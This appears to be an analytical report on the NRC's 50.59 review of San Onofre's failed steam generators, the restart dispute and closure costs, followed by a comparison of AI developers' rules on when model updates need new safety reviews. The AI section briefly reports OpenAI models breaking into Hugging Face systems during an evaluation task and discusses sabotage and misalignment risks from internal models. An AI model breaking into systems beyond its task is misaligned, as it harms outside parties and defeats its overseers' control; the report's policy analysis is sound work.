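Region IV defended the decision in a memorandum of August 14, 2014. It wrote that the NRC can approve a method generically, by accepting a manufacturer's technical report, or for one plant, through that plant's license. The region acknowledged that the research reports fit neither description and relied instead on Comanche Peak, where the NRC had accepted ABAQUS in a published safety evaluation when it licensed the plant.

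This defense answers half of the objection. The NRC had approved ABAQUS for Comanche Peak, but the approved use was calculating how pipes move after a rupture. The section of the plant's report that Region IV cited covers high-energy piping "other than" the main loop of the reactor coolant system, whereas Edison used ABAQUS to analyze the structural integrity of that system, including the steam generators. On a literal reading of the rule, the inspector general had the better argument.

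The literal reading leaves open how broad an "application" is. The NRC had approved ABAQUS many times for calculating stress in metal parts, but perhaps never for calculating the stresses in a steam generator of this type. Officials also described Edison's use differently, as tube stress analysis in the follow-up inspector's account and as the structural integrity of the reactor coolant system in the inspection report.

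| How to classify the switch to ABAQUS | Who took this view | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A changed element of the existing method | Edison; the acting head of reactor regulation leaned this way | Close agreement between the programs is enough |
| A new method with a sufficiently similar approval | Region IV | No amendment, but Edison's record was faulty |
| A new method with no approval shown for this use | The two branch chiefs | The NRC should not have closed the item |

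The first view is more plausible than the dispute suggests, because both are general-purpose programs. That view would also make the words "intended application" irrelevant. But Dapas and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the NRC's 50.59 experts agreed there had been a violation, and they planned a notice to owners to clarify the agency's position. They repeated the inspectors' explanation that the violation was minor because the change had no reasonable likelihood of ever requiring approval. That explanation assumes the point in dispute, because a new method without the right approval requires an amendment no matter how small its effect.

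The outcome made no difference to the tubes, because neither program calculated the steam flow. The case still shows how much experienced inspectors can disagree about one line of a package, even with the text of the rule, the owner's records and two years to consider them.

### The question that nobody answered

The inspector general found that the 2012 team had never documented whether the replacement as a whole had needed an amendment. The team leader and the 2014 deputy administrator of Region IV said that, based on what the NRC had inspected, it had not needed one, but both accepted that sampling could have missed something. The acting head of reactor regulation could not conclude either way until somebody evaluated the missing items. The deputy administrator doubted that evaluating them would be a good use of resources at a closed plant.

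The inspector general therefore found "no assurance" that the 2009 inspectors had reached the right conclusion. This finding is narrower than the plant's critics wanted, because it concerns the NRC's evidence and leaves open whether Edison broke the rule.

Dapas and colleagues gave a firmer answer five months later, writing that the 2012 inspections had found Edison's conclusion consistent with 50.59. The inspections supported this for the items they covered, but not for the whole replacement, because inspectors had not examined the 14 or more missing method changes.

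The former deputy administrator of Region IV and some of the agency's staff made a stronger accusation. They thought Edison had violated criterion (ii), because the steam conditions and the weak support at the top of the tubes raised the likelihood of a malfunction by more than a minimal amount. He said Edison knew that some of the flow and stability values looked wrong and had accepted them on engineering judgment. Other staff agreed that the increase was more than minimal but thought it unfair to cite Edison for something it had not known at the time.

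The disagreement is about whether criterion (ii) refers to a change's actual effect or to the effect the owner could reasonably have expected. Under the first reading, every serious design error in a safety component becomes a 50.59 violation in hindsight, even when the owner's review was careful. Under the second, the case depends on what Edison should have concluded from its own engineers' doubts about the void fraction and the flow speeds. The second reading suits a rule that owners must apply before they build. It would also have required the NRC to examine those doubts as a 50.59 matter, but the agency pursued them only under design control.

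According to the former deputy administrator, Region IV held back partly because Friends of the Earth had already raised the question with the NRC. The group had filed a petition on June 18, 2012, arguing that Edison had violated 50.59 by replacing the generators without an amendment. In November the commissioners sent that part of the filing to the staff under 10 CFR 2.206, which lets anyone ask the NRC to take enforcement action. The group wanted the agency to order Edison to apply for an amendment covering the generators' design and installation. In January 2013 it also asked the NRC to suspend the plant's licenses until the agency had amended them.

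The NRC extended its deadline more than once, citing the complexity of the issues, and issued its final decision on July 28, 2015, more than three years after the petition. It found the request moot because Edison had certified that it had permanently shut down both reactors and removed their fuel. The law therefore already prohibited Edison from running them, and an amendment would not have made the closed plant any safer. When Friends of the Earth objected that this did not address the violation, the NRC replied that the shutdown had achieved the result the group sought and that the violation could not reasonably be expected to recur.

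The reasoning is sound for the order the group requested. But it does not explain why the NRC could not rule on Edison's past conduct, since the agency issued its final design control violation in December 2013, six months after Edison retired the plant. Region IV had left the question to the petition process, which let the NRC close the matter without ruling on it.

### Would an amendment review have found the error?

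Two officials who had led Region IV thought an amendment review would have stopped the design. The regional administrator from 2007 to 2013 told the inspector general that the generators were "basically unlicensable". He accepted that a license amendment would not validate a design, but said that the Standard Review Plan, the staff's review manual, would have led reviewers to ask good questions. He said they would certainly have questioned a 95 percent acceptance limit for the void fraction, because no other plant exceeded 90 percent.

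His argument holds even if nobody would have found the mistake in Mitsubishi's flow program. The program's results were wrong, but they showed a void fraction of 95 percent, so a reviewer only had to notice that the design was unusual and ask why. His argument is better than that of his former deputy, who said the NRC would not have approved the design under any conditions. The deputy was describing the generators as engineers understood them after the leak, but an application in 2008 would have included Mitsubishi's own results, with a highest stability ratio of 0.54, which appeared to leave a comfortable margin.

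Other officials doubted that reviewers would have looked inside the calculation. Region IV's deputy administrator in 2014 described the problem as an error carried forward from one step to the next. He said that if an owner explains its model and reports the result, the NRC may accept the output, and its review will not reveal a mistake in the modeling or the inputs. The acting head of reactor regulation was not convinced that the analysis supporting the design would have led the staff to anticipate the wear. The deputy executive director took a middle position, saying that reviewers would have "touched those issues" and could have found the problem.

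The former regional administrator assumes that the application would have included the void fraction, that reviewers would have known the figures for other plants, and that they would have kept asking until they had a good answer. Dapas and colleagues provide some support for the comparison with other plants. They found that San Onofre's steam conditions appeared to be outside the range of successful industry experience, but they had limited data and made the comparison after the leak.

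Their review also weakens his argument, because the manual he relied on contained very little guidance on this. A 2007 revision made clear that the staff should evaluate steam generator tube vibration, but was vague about how closely. The section on thermal and hydraulic design covered the reactor core. Dapas and colleagues thought the staff would need additional guidance to review the methods for calculating flow around the tubes. A conscientious reviewer in 2008 might have asked about the void fraction, but the manual would not have required it.

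The last assumption is the weakest, because Edison's own engineers had asked about the void fraction and the flow program during the design and had accepted Mitsubishi's answers. NRC reviewers could easily have received the same answers. Unlike Edison's engineers, though, they could have refused the amendment, and they had no stake in the delivery schedule. They also had the means to check those answers. The researcher on the 2012 team found the discrepancy by running a separate flow model during a three-month inspection.

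The skeptics assume that reviewers would not have run such a model. That is plausible for an ordinary review, in which the staff reads the owner's analysis and asks questions about it, but less plausible when a reviewer has already identified the component as an outlier. The skeptics have a stronger case about in-plane vibration, but reviewers did not need to foresee it, because with corrected flow speeds the design would have failed Mitsubishi's own out-of-plane test.

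The history of other steam generator replacements cannot settle whether a license amendment would have caught the error. Plants made 53 replacements under 50.59, with one failure of this kind, and six after a license amendment, apparently with none. If the two routes were equally risky, we would expect about 0.1 failures among the six, so the absence of failures there is almost no evidence that the amendment route is safer.

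The files on those six amendments would be more useful because they should show whether reviewers asked for void fractions, compared them with other plants' figures or ran their own flow calculations. If the staff routinely did any of these, the former regional administrator has a strong case. If the files contain only questions about leakage limits and accident pressures, the skeptics are probably right. San Onofre's own narrow amendment covered matters like these, but it is weak evidence because Edison had not asked the NRC to approve the design.

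A blind trial could also help. Reviewers unfamiliar with the San Onofre case would receive its 2008 design reports, mixed with reports for generators that have run well, and would use the guidance from that time. Mitsubishi's earlier triangular-pattern designs would make good comparisons because they contained the same gap error but never became unstable. A reviewer who had found the error would flag those designs too, so flagging only San Onofre would mean the reviewer had noticed that its design was an outlier.

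On the existing evidence, the NRC would probably have asked about the void fraction in a full review if the application had reported it. The chance that this would have led to a corrected calculation is about even.

### What the NRC changed

In March 2014 the NRC's chief staff officer ordered a review of the lessons from San Onofre. Dapas and colleagues reported a year later. One of the report's three signatories headed Region IV and another headed the reactor regulation office, so both were assessing the work of their own organizations.

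They concluded that 50.59 was still adequate, including for major components, because the design error arose before Edison began its 50.59 review. They wrote that the faults in Edison's paperwork were "tangential to the technical cause". That is fair, but it does not address the former regional administrator's concern that an inspection program based on samples may be the wrong place to examine a major component of the reactor coolant system. He thought an amendment was worth the effort for such a component, and he wanted the NRC to consider excluding some design changes from 50.59.

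The reviewers also decided against adding inspection hours. A recent study of the inspection program had found no need for more, and extra hours for 50.59 would have required a larger budget or cuts elsewhere. Regions could still request more time for a complex modification.

The report lists 17 actions. Seven concern 50.59, steam generator design or the inspection of manufacturers, and five concern communication with the public. The table shows the NRC's progress on the main technical actions as of March 2015.

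| Action | Status in March 2015 |
|---|---|
| Correct a misleading sentence in the industry's 50.59 guide | Staff were drafting a notice to owners and an exception in the NRC's endorsement of the guide |
| Tell owners about the faults in Edison's review | Second notice planned |
| Train staff on 50.59 | Workshops under way, formal training to follow |
| Clarify how project managers review owners' updates and change summaries | Working group formed |
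| Write guidance on which steam generators need a detailed review | In development |
| Press industry for design standards against in-plane vibration | Letter sent in August 2014, discussions continuing |
| Inspect design work at manufacturers' plants | Pilot inspections planned |

The completed steps were mostly administrative. The NRC had awarded a contract for help with public meetings, submitted proposed changes to its enforcement and inspection manuals, and received a first report from a task group on public meetings. In its July 2015 decision on the petition, the NRC still described the improvements to the 50.59 process as "underway".

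The guidance on steam generators would have made the most difference at San Onofre. Reviewers would first ask whether a new design was equivalent to a proven one or a justified extrapolation from it. If they could not readily confirm that, they would review the design in detail, possibly including the calculation methods. The NRC wanted inspectors to be able to use the same test when an owner had not applied for an amendment. A design with the highest void fraction in the industry would then attract attention with or without an application, if the owner disclosed the figure and the NRC had other plants' figures to compare it with.

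The NRC would also scrutinize manufacturers more closely. It had not inspected Mitsubishi's work while the company designed and built San Onofre's generators. It had decided in 2003 that it could rely on owners to oversee their suppliers. The review identified two warning signs for choosing which manufacturers to inspect: proprietary design software that no regulator or industry body had accepted, and analysis methods without rigorous acceptance criteria or safety factors. Both were present in Mitsubishi's work by 2008, and an inspector could have recognized them without finding the error in the flow speeds.

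## Whether the damaged plant could restart, and why it closed

While inspectors were still determining whether Edison had needed approval to install the generators, Edison wanted to restart one of the reactors. Section 50.59 has no procedure for a change that has already failed. Someone had to decide whether the plant was fit to restart. It was also legally unclear whether running a reactor differently to spare its damaged generators was itself a change that needed a license amendment.

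### A shutdown by agreement

On March 23, 2012, Edison sent the NRC a list of what it would do before restarting either reactor. Elmo Collins, the head of Region IV, confirmed the list by telephone and recorded it four days later in the NRC's *Confirmatory Action Letter* (2012). NRC staff use such letters to record steps an owner has agreed to take to address a safety concern, often because a letter is quicker than an order. Edison's promises were voluntary, but Collins warned that the NRC might issue an order if Edison broke them.

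The letter listed seven actions. For Unit 2, Edison had to find out why Unit 3's tubes had worn against each other, prevent the same thing in Unit 2, and explain to the NRC why it believed the unit would run safely. It also had to propose operating limits or inspections, including a shutdown partway through the operating cycle. The five actions for Unit 3 required the same kind of work, plus pressure tests and plugging worn tubes. Neither reactor could restart until NRC staff had reviewed the work and given written permission.

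The local television station ABC7 called this an order in *NRC orders San Onofre nuclear units to remain shut down*, and in practice it worked like one. The legal form still mattered because the Atomic Energy Act gives a right to request a hearing on license amendments but not on checks that an owner has done what it promised.

### Why 70 percent

On October 3, 2012, Dietrich (2012), Edison's chief nuclear officer, reported that the company had completed the actions for Unit 2. Edison proposed to run the reactor at no more than 70 percent power for 150 days, then shut it down and inspect every tube. It had already plugged about 3 percent of the tubes in each of the unit's generators. The plugged tubes included the two that had worn against each other and others in the region where Unit 3's tubes had become unstable.

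Edison explained in slides for a 2012 meeting with the NRC that at lower power the mixture around the tubes is slower and wetter, which makes instability less likely. It arrived at 70 percent by comparing San Onofre's steam quality, a measure of dryness, with that of generators at other plants that had never become unstable. San Onofre's steam quality was higher than theirs at full power and in the same range at 70 percent. At an NRC briefing in February 2013, Mitsubishi agreed that the reduction would bring steam quality into the range of Mitsubishi's other generators.

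This argument is sensible because it doesn't require calculating exactly when in-plane vibration begins, but other plants' tubes may have been better supported. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Edison thought that all but two of Unit 2's almost 20,000 tubes had been effectively supported for 21 months. But AREVA acknowledged in its assessment for Edison that wear at the anti-vibration bars would gradually loosen that support. One unstable tube can also strike its neighbor and set it moving, so the instability could spread.

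Edison set the 150-day limit so that, if its calculations were wrong, the wear would probably not go far enough to break a tube. It also estimated that Unit 2's tubes would stay sound for only another eleven months at full power, whereas the original generators had lasted about 28 years. Edison had no restart plan for Unit 3, and in March 2013 it expected the NRC's review of that unit to take several more years.

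### A conflict with the technical specifications

The NRC staff sent Edison more than 70 questions about the plan. The most important turned out to be number 32, from December 2012. The technical specifications required the tubes to keep their strength "over the full range of normal operating conditions", and the license allowed the reactor to produce up to 3,438 megawatts of heat. The staff asked how Edison could show that the tubes met this requirement up to full power when it planned to run the reactor at no more than 70 percent.

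Edison responded with the April 2013 request for an amendment that would have applied for one operating cycle, roughly 18 to 24 months. NRC staff proposed to find that the amendment involved no significant hazards, which would have let them issue it before any hearing. According to the NRC, before a restart its staff also had to finish inspecting Edison's corrective actions, complete a technical evaluation of the tubes, and hold a public meeting near the plant.

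### The argument before the Licensing Board

Friends of the Earth had asked for a hearing in June 2012, in the same filing that challenged the original installation. The group argued that the confirmatory action letter and everything that followed from it amounted to a *de facto* license amendment, an approval that changes what a license allows without the formal process. In November the commissioners referred this claim to an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of three administrative judges.

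To decide whether an approval is a *de facto* license amendment, courts and the NRC have generally asked whether it gives the owner greater operating authority or otherwise alters the license. One federal appeals court found an amendment when the NRC let the owner of a closed reactor dismantle major parts of it, which the license did not allow. Another found no amendment when the NRC let a reactor at Three Mile Island restart under restrictions, because the owner could follow them without changing its license.

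Edison and the NRC staff wanted the judges to consider only the four-page letter recording Edison's promises. The staff said any amendment the restart required would be handled separately. Edison added that plant owners might refuse to sign such letters if doing so could lead to hearings. Friends of the Earth answered that the letter had started a process meant to authorize a restart, and that the public needed a chance to be heard before the staff decided.

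The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board sided with Friends of the Earth on May 13, 2013. In its *Memorandum and Order* (2013), the board agreed that the letter alone did not change the license, but concluded that a restart under Edison's plan would. It gave three independent reasons, some stronger than others.

The judges' best argument concerns the technical specifications. They held that a reactor limited to 70 percent power could not satisfy a requirement covering the full range up to 100 percent. Edison had already applied for an amendment on this point, and the NRC's own lawyer had told the judges that lowering a reactor's licensed maximum power would require one. Edison could have argued that the tubes met the requirement for the planned 150-day run, because it estimated that they would stay sound for eleven months at full power. The judges cited the estimate without considering this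 argument, and the NRC staff had not finished reviewing Edison's case.

The judges also found that Unit 2 would be operating outside the scope of its license. According to the safety analysis report, the designers had kept the tubes' critical vibration frequencies well away from any expected in operation. The damage at Unit 3 showed that this was not true of the new design, which Unit 2 shared. Edison replied that the original analysis was fine and that the generators were defective because they did not perform as specified. The judges acknowledged that the regulations do not define the "scope" of a license. If any unforeseen damage took a plant outside its license, owners would need amendments for many problems that they can repair. But plugging worn tubes did not remove the tendency to vibrate, so San Onofre was a stronger case for an amendment than most.

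The judges' remaining reason, that the restart would be a test or experiment requiring approval under criterion (viii), is the weakest. Edison did plan to run the reactor and then use the measured wear to check its theory, which had little experimental support because Westinghouse had tried and failed to produce in-plane instability in tests. But the judges relied on the plan's inconsistency with the safety analysis report, which is part of the rule's definition of a test. Meeting that definition brings an activity under 50.59 but does not show that the owner has departed from a method of evaluation, as criterion (viii) requires. The judges also argued that Edison would have to add a new vibration analysis to the report, but they did not clearly separate this argument from the question of whether the restart was a test.

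### What remains of the ruling

Edison announced the plant's retirement on June 7, the last day for asking the commissioners to review the ruling. The NRC staff then moved to vacate, or cancel, the ruling. Friends of the Earth and the states of New York and Vermont objected. The commissioners granted the motion on December 5, 2013, in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2013), because no reactor was left to restart. They followed their usual practice for cases that end before a review and took no position on whether the judges had been right.

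Vacating the ruling did not remove a binding precedent, because a licensing board's decisions bind later boards only if the commissioners have reviewed them. Lawyers can still cite the ruling, and a future board can adopt its reasoning if it finds that reasoning persuasive. Allison Macfarlane, the NRC's chairman, agreed with the result but questioned vacating rulings as a matter of routine. She worried that vacating this one would look like a rejection on the merits, which nobody had reviewed, and she wanted anyone asking for a ruling to be vacated in the future to give detailed reasons.

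The NRC staff disagreed with the judges. Dapas and colleagues concluded in 2015 that the letter had been appropriate, and planned to clarify in the agency's Enforcement Manual that neither issuing nor closing such a letter amends a license. As evidence, they noted that a question from the staff had led Edison to request an amendment through the normal process. This is a fair answer on the technical specifications, but Edison's request did not address the judges' other two reasons. The commissioners had also restated, in a December 2014 case about the St. Lucie plant in Florida, that oversight meant only to ensure compliance with a license does not give anyone a right to a hearing. An owner and its opponents could still disagree about whether a particular restart plan goes beyond compliance.

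### Why Edison gave up

In its announcement, Southern California Edison (2013) blamed the closure on "continuing uncertainty about when or if" the plant might return to service, and said this uncertainty was bad for customers, investors and planning the region's electricity supply. According to Davis (2013), in *SONGS to retire, decommission*, Ted Craver, who ran Edison's parent company, said in a conference call that day that the Licensing Board's ruling was the "definitive" event because it showed the owners that the restart process would be long. Goldberg (2013), in *SoCal Edison Will Close Troubled Calif. Nuke Plant*, also reported that Edison thought restoring the plant to full capacity would cost too much when regulators might not allow a restart.

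Craver's explanation is plausible, but the ruling probably tipped a decision that was already close. Edison could have asked the commissioners to overturn the ruling or sought a broader amendment, although the staff would have found it harder to say that a restart with a newly discovered kind of tube damage involved no significant hazards. Even a quick approval would have let only one of the two similar reactors run, at 70 percent power, for 150 days before the next inspection. That is about 35 percent of the plant's normal output. Edison also had a financial reason to emphasize regulatory delay, because California was deciding how much of the bill Edison's customers should pay.

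### The bill

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) opened an investigation into the shutdown in October 2012. State law allows the commission to stop utilities from charging customers for a major power plant that has been out of service for nine months. The commission ordered the utilities to track every San Onofre cost from January 1, 2012, and made the amounts they collected subject to refund. Edison owned 78 percent of the plant, San Diego Gas & Electric 20 percent and the city of Riverside 2 percent.

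The table's figures for the replacement project, the plant's value and its running costs come from a draft of CPUC's *Order Instituting Investigation Regarding San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station*. The replacement power figure is from the *Los Angeles Times*, as repeated in the American Nuclear Society's *San Onofre reactors face divergent paths to restart*. Energy Industry Report's *California* (2013) reported Edison's estimate of its loss on the closure, and Herchenroeder's *CPUC Argues SONGS Settlement Lawsuit is Moot* (2017) reported the settlement. Some of the amounts overlap, so they can't be added together.

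| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Authorized cost of the steam generator replacement | Up to $671 million |
| Plant value on which customers were paying a return in 2012 | Over $800 million |
| Yearly operation and maintenance in customers' rates | Over $300 million |
| Replacement power by early October 2012 | $142 million |
| Edison's after-tax charge on closing the plant | $300 million to $425 million |
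| Cost of the closure divided by the 2014 settlement | $4.7 billion |
| Customers' share under that settlement | $3.3 billion |

Six parties proposed the settlement in April 2014. They included Edison, San Diego Gas & Electric, two consumer advocates and Friends of the Earth, according to Southern California Edison's *Joint Response*. The CPUC approved it that year, but critics went to court to reverse it. In January 2017 the CPUC argued that the lawsuit was moot because the agency had already dealt with the problems behind the deal. A later revision reduced what customers had to pay. Edison also sought compensation from Mitsubishi, which denied that a computer error in the design had caused the wear. An arbitration tribunal eventually awarded the plant's owners a small part of what they had claimed.

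### Two kinds of harm

The harm to safety was very small, although Unit 3 had been running with some tubes too weak to withstand certain accidents. The $4.7 billion economic loss is poor evidence that 50.59 is too lax, because the rule covers only safety. A design error could cause the same loss by making a plant uneconomic without weakening any barrier, and the NRC would have no reason to prevent it.

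How far a regulator should rely on the owner's self-interest depends partly on how much the owner stands to lose. The 2014 settlement would have left customers paying about 70 percent of the multibillion-dollar cost, which weakens the owner's incentive to check its supplier's work. The CPUC had approved the replacement on the understanding that it would not normally review the spending afterwards if the project stayed within its budget. That protected customers against cost overruns but not against generators that came in on budget and wore out within two years. An independent flow calculation during the design would have cost very little by comparison, and customers had as much reason as the NRC to want one.

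## Which AI model updates trigger a new safety review today

No American regulator licenses general-purpose AI models, so a developer that changes one has no license to amend. Developers often change released models by training them further, connecting them to tools such as web browsers, rewriting their standing instructions, or widening their permissions. Any of these changes can make an earlier safety test out of date, much as a new steam generator makes parts of a plant's safety analysis report out of date.

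AI developers wrote most of the rules on when to test a model again. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea of a published safety framework in 2023. Anthropic piloted the first one that September, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with frameworks. The frameworks are voluntary and cover severe risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. Laws in Europe and some American states now add further duties.

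### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ties its reviews to the Risk Reports it publishes. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026) commits the company to issuing one every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a chosen date and certain internal ones. It describes the models' capabilities and protections and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

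Between reports, Anthropic must analyze an individual model in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose severe risks it has already analyzed in public. The second is when it determines that a model used only by employees could pose significantly greater risks than any it has analyzed, and in that case it must publish the analysis within 30 days. The only risks that count for internal models are that a model might sabotage the company's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, or that it might dramatically speed up AI research.

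Anthropic therefore compares an updated model with the riskiest model already analyzed, regardless of how risky the updated model's previous version was. This makes sense when the protections are the same, because an analysis of a stronger model usually covers a weaker one. It also avoids a weakness of 50.59, under which each small increase can become part of the baseline for the next, because Anthropic's baseline changes only when the company publishes a new analysis.

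An update that weakens a safeguard without making the model more capable meets neither test. Anthropic handles that case separately. It promises to keep its protections in line with the latest Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. It also promises to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. As with the summaries that plant owners send the NRC every two years, outsiders learn of a change after it has happened.

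"Significantly" has no numerical threshold. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it set a simpler test by committing to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" that one. Anthropic (2026) published such a report for Opus 4.6 in February. Reviewers applying this test at least know which model to compare against, although they may still disagree about whether a new model clearly exceeds it.

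Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) identifies the officer as Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, and reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Like Edison at San Onofre, Anthropic makes the judgment itself and has a large financial interest in the answer. The policy adds some internal checks, including that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and that staff can report violations anonymously. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with power to appoint directors, must approve a report if the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks.

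Outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The trust can also request one. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. It publishes its comments but has no veto.

### A threshold that is hard to pin down

The threshold for automated AI research matters most here because it determines when outside review becomes mandatory. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice the earlier rate for reasons that plausibly include automation. The earlier rate is the fastest progress sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

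In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power for training and make training three times as efficient. Together these changes increase "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for better methods, ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold increase.

Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it in July. Under the April version, doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress. In July the company decided that the threshold is not crossed if progress holds steady only because AI's help offsets a slowdown from other causes. Both times, it chose the reading that is harder to meet. Anthropic has reasons for these changes and publishes a log of every revision, but its board can approve a new definition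 in consultation with the trust, whereas the NRC needed a public rulemaking to change the wording of 50.59.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) tested the company's judgment on this point. METR's researchers had a private version of the August Risk Report and other internal data. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts access to models.

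Anthropic may since have reached the same view. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news brief, relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had activated part of its policy. It also relayed a claim that the wording of Anthropic's share-sale filing had changed from "may imminently meet" the company's threshold for accelerated AI development to "has met" it. If this second-hand evidence is right, every heavily redacted Risk Report on these models now needs an outside reviewer.

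The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was far enough below the capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to delay models only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who thinks the change abandons a promise to stop when the company cannot show that the risk is under control. Anthropic must still publish evidence when a model meets a trigger, but a bad result no longer automatically leads to a delay.

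### OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, requires a safety review before a model can move to a stage with wider access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes three stages. In the research stage, models run in isolated computing environments with no live internet connection. In internal deployment, employees use them for practical work, and in external deployment, they become available to other people and organizations.

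At each stage, OpenAI considers whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, without needing an older version for comparison. A stage review can catch a risk that a comparison of capabilities would miss, because the same model becomes more dangerous when it gains access to the internet or a company's files. Internal use is also a stage, before any customer sees the model.

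When OpenAI updates a model that is already public, the model does not enter a new stage of release, so updates need a separate rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching one of its capability thresholds, unless an existing report on safeguards addresses the risk. OpenAI's examples include significant new features, letting customers train the model further, and minor updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability.

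Of the developers' rules, this one is closest in structure to 50.59, because the engineer starts from an existing analysis and asks whether it still applies. The last example is hard to apply, however, because nobody can know that a minor update has brought an unexpectedly large gain without testing it. The developer therefore has to do some testing before deciding whether the rule requires it.

Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee provides oversight. In November OpenAI wrote only that its stage decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, describes its coverage of misaligned models in internal use as welcome but a weak commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally don't set a required level of assurance.

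In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete an evaluation task. OpenAI paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, 2026). On August 7 it also paused internal activities involving Astra, an upcoming model, because tests suggested that it might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework. After further tests, OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that it did (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI reserves this level for models that, given suitable tools, can find new weaknesses in many strongly defended systems and work out how to exploit them with little human direction.

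A break-in and a measured capability had each led to a new review within weeks, and in both cases the danger arose before release. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company said the break-in was not the only reason for its stricter measures.

### Google DeepMind

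Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, uses capability thresholds that it calls critical capability levels. A model that reaches one could cause severe harm without added protections. The company promises on its policy web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, to detect when models reach these levels "throughout the model lifecycle", which covers updates as well as launches.

Version 3.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has the clearest rule on which updates count. It called for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first release to outside users, and another for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. Because the rule compares versions of the same model, it is easier to apply than Anthropic's, but a series of small improvements could more easily avoid review if none were material on its own. Flynn, King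 and Dragan (2025) announced that this version extended the company's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced ability in machine-learning research. iTnews also noted the closer oversight of internal deployments in *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* (2025).

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, followed on April 17. It treats the risks of misaligned models and automated AI research as one area and includes a section on governance. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) judged the update an improvement but found the governance section thin, because decisions still rest on internal judgment and accountability to outsiders is limited. The company involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", so it decides when to involve them unless a law requires it.

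### The computing-power triggers that came before

All three developers first used numerical thresholds to decide when to run new tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for them after a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of improvements after the main training run. OpenAI (2023), in the first version of its framework, set the threshold at a doubling of effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training.

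The table converts the compute limits into months, using the ninefold annual increase from Anthropic's illustration and the 81-fold annual increase that would count as double that rate. Real rates differ, but the pattern would be the same.

| Developer's early limit | Months between tests at 9 times a year | Months between tests at 81 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 2 times | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic: 4 times | 7.6 | 3.8 |
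| Google DeepMind: 6 times | 9.8 | 4.9 |

Unlike a calendar limit, a compute limit makes tests more frequent when progress speeds up. A developer knows its computing budget before training begins, so it has little room to argue about whether the limit applies. But a compute limit does not cover a new tool or a looser permission, and it may require a full round of tests for a model that has barely changed.

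The calendar limit failed for a different reason. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and found that testing every three months pushed its teams to work quickly instead of improving their methods. That October, it extended the interval to six months and kept the fourfold compute limit. Version 3.4 replaces the calendar limit with regular Risk Reports, and the compute limit with a judgment that a model is "significantly more capable".

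Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the decision likewise depends on whether a model could plausibly reach a threshold. The newer criteria are more closely tied to risk, which comes from what a model can do, but they are harder for outsiders to check. An auditor with a developer's computing records could have found a missed fourfold increase in computing, but would need the developer's test results, and probably new tests, to dispute a judgment about capability.

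### What the law counts as a modified model

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems sold for particular high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants, separately from the general-purpose models they may be built on. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before it reaches the market. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

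Even in a system that keeps learning in use, a change does not trigger a new assessment if the provider specified it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the time of the first assessment. The documentation serves as a baseline, similar to the safety analysis report. But providers assess many high-risk systems themselves, so no outsider has approved the baseline or the planned changes. Some systems, including many medical devices, need an independent assessor.

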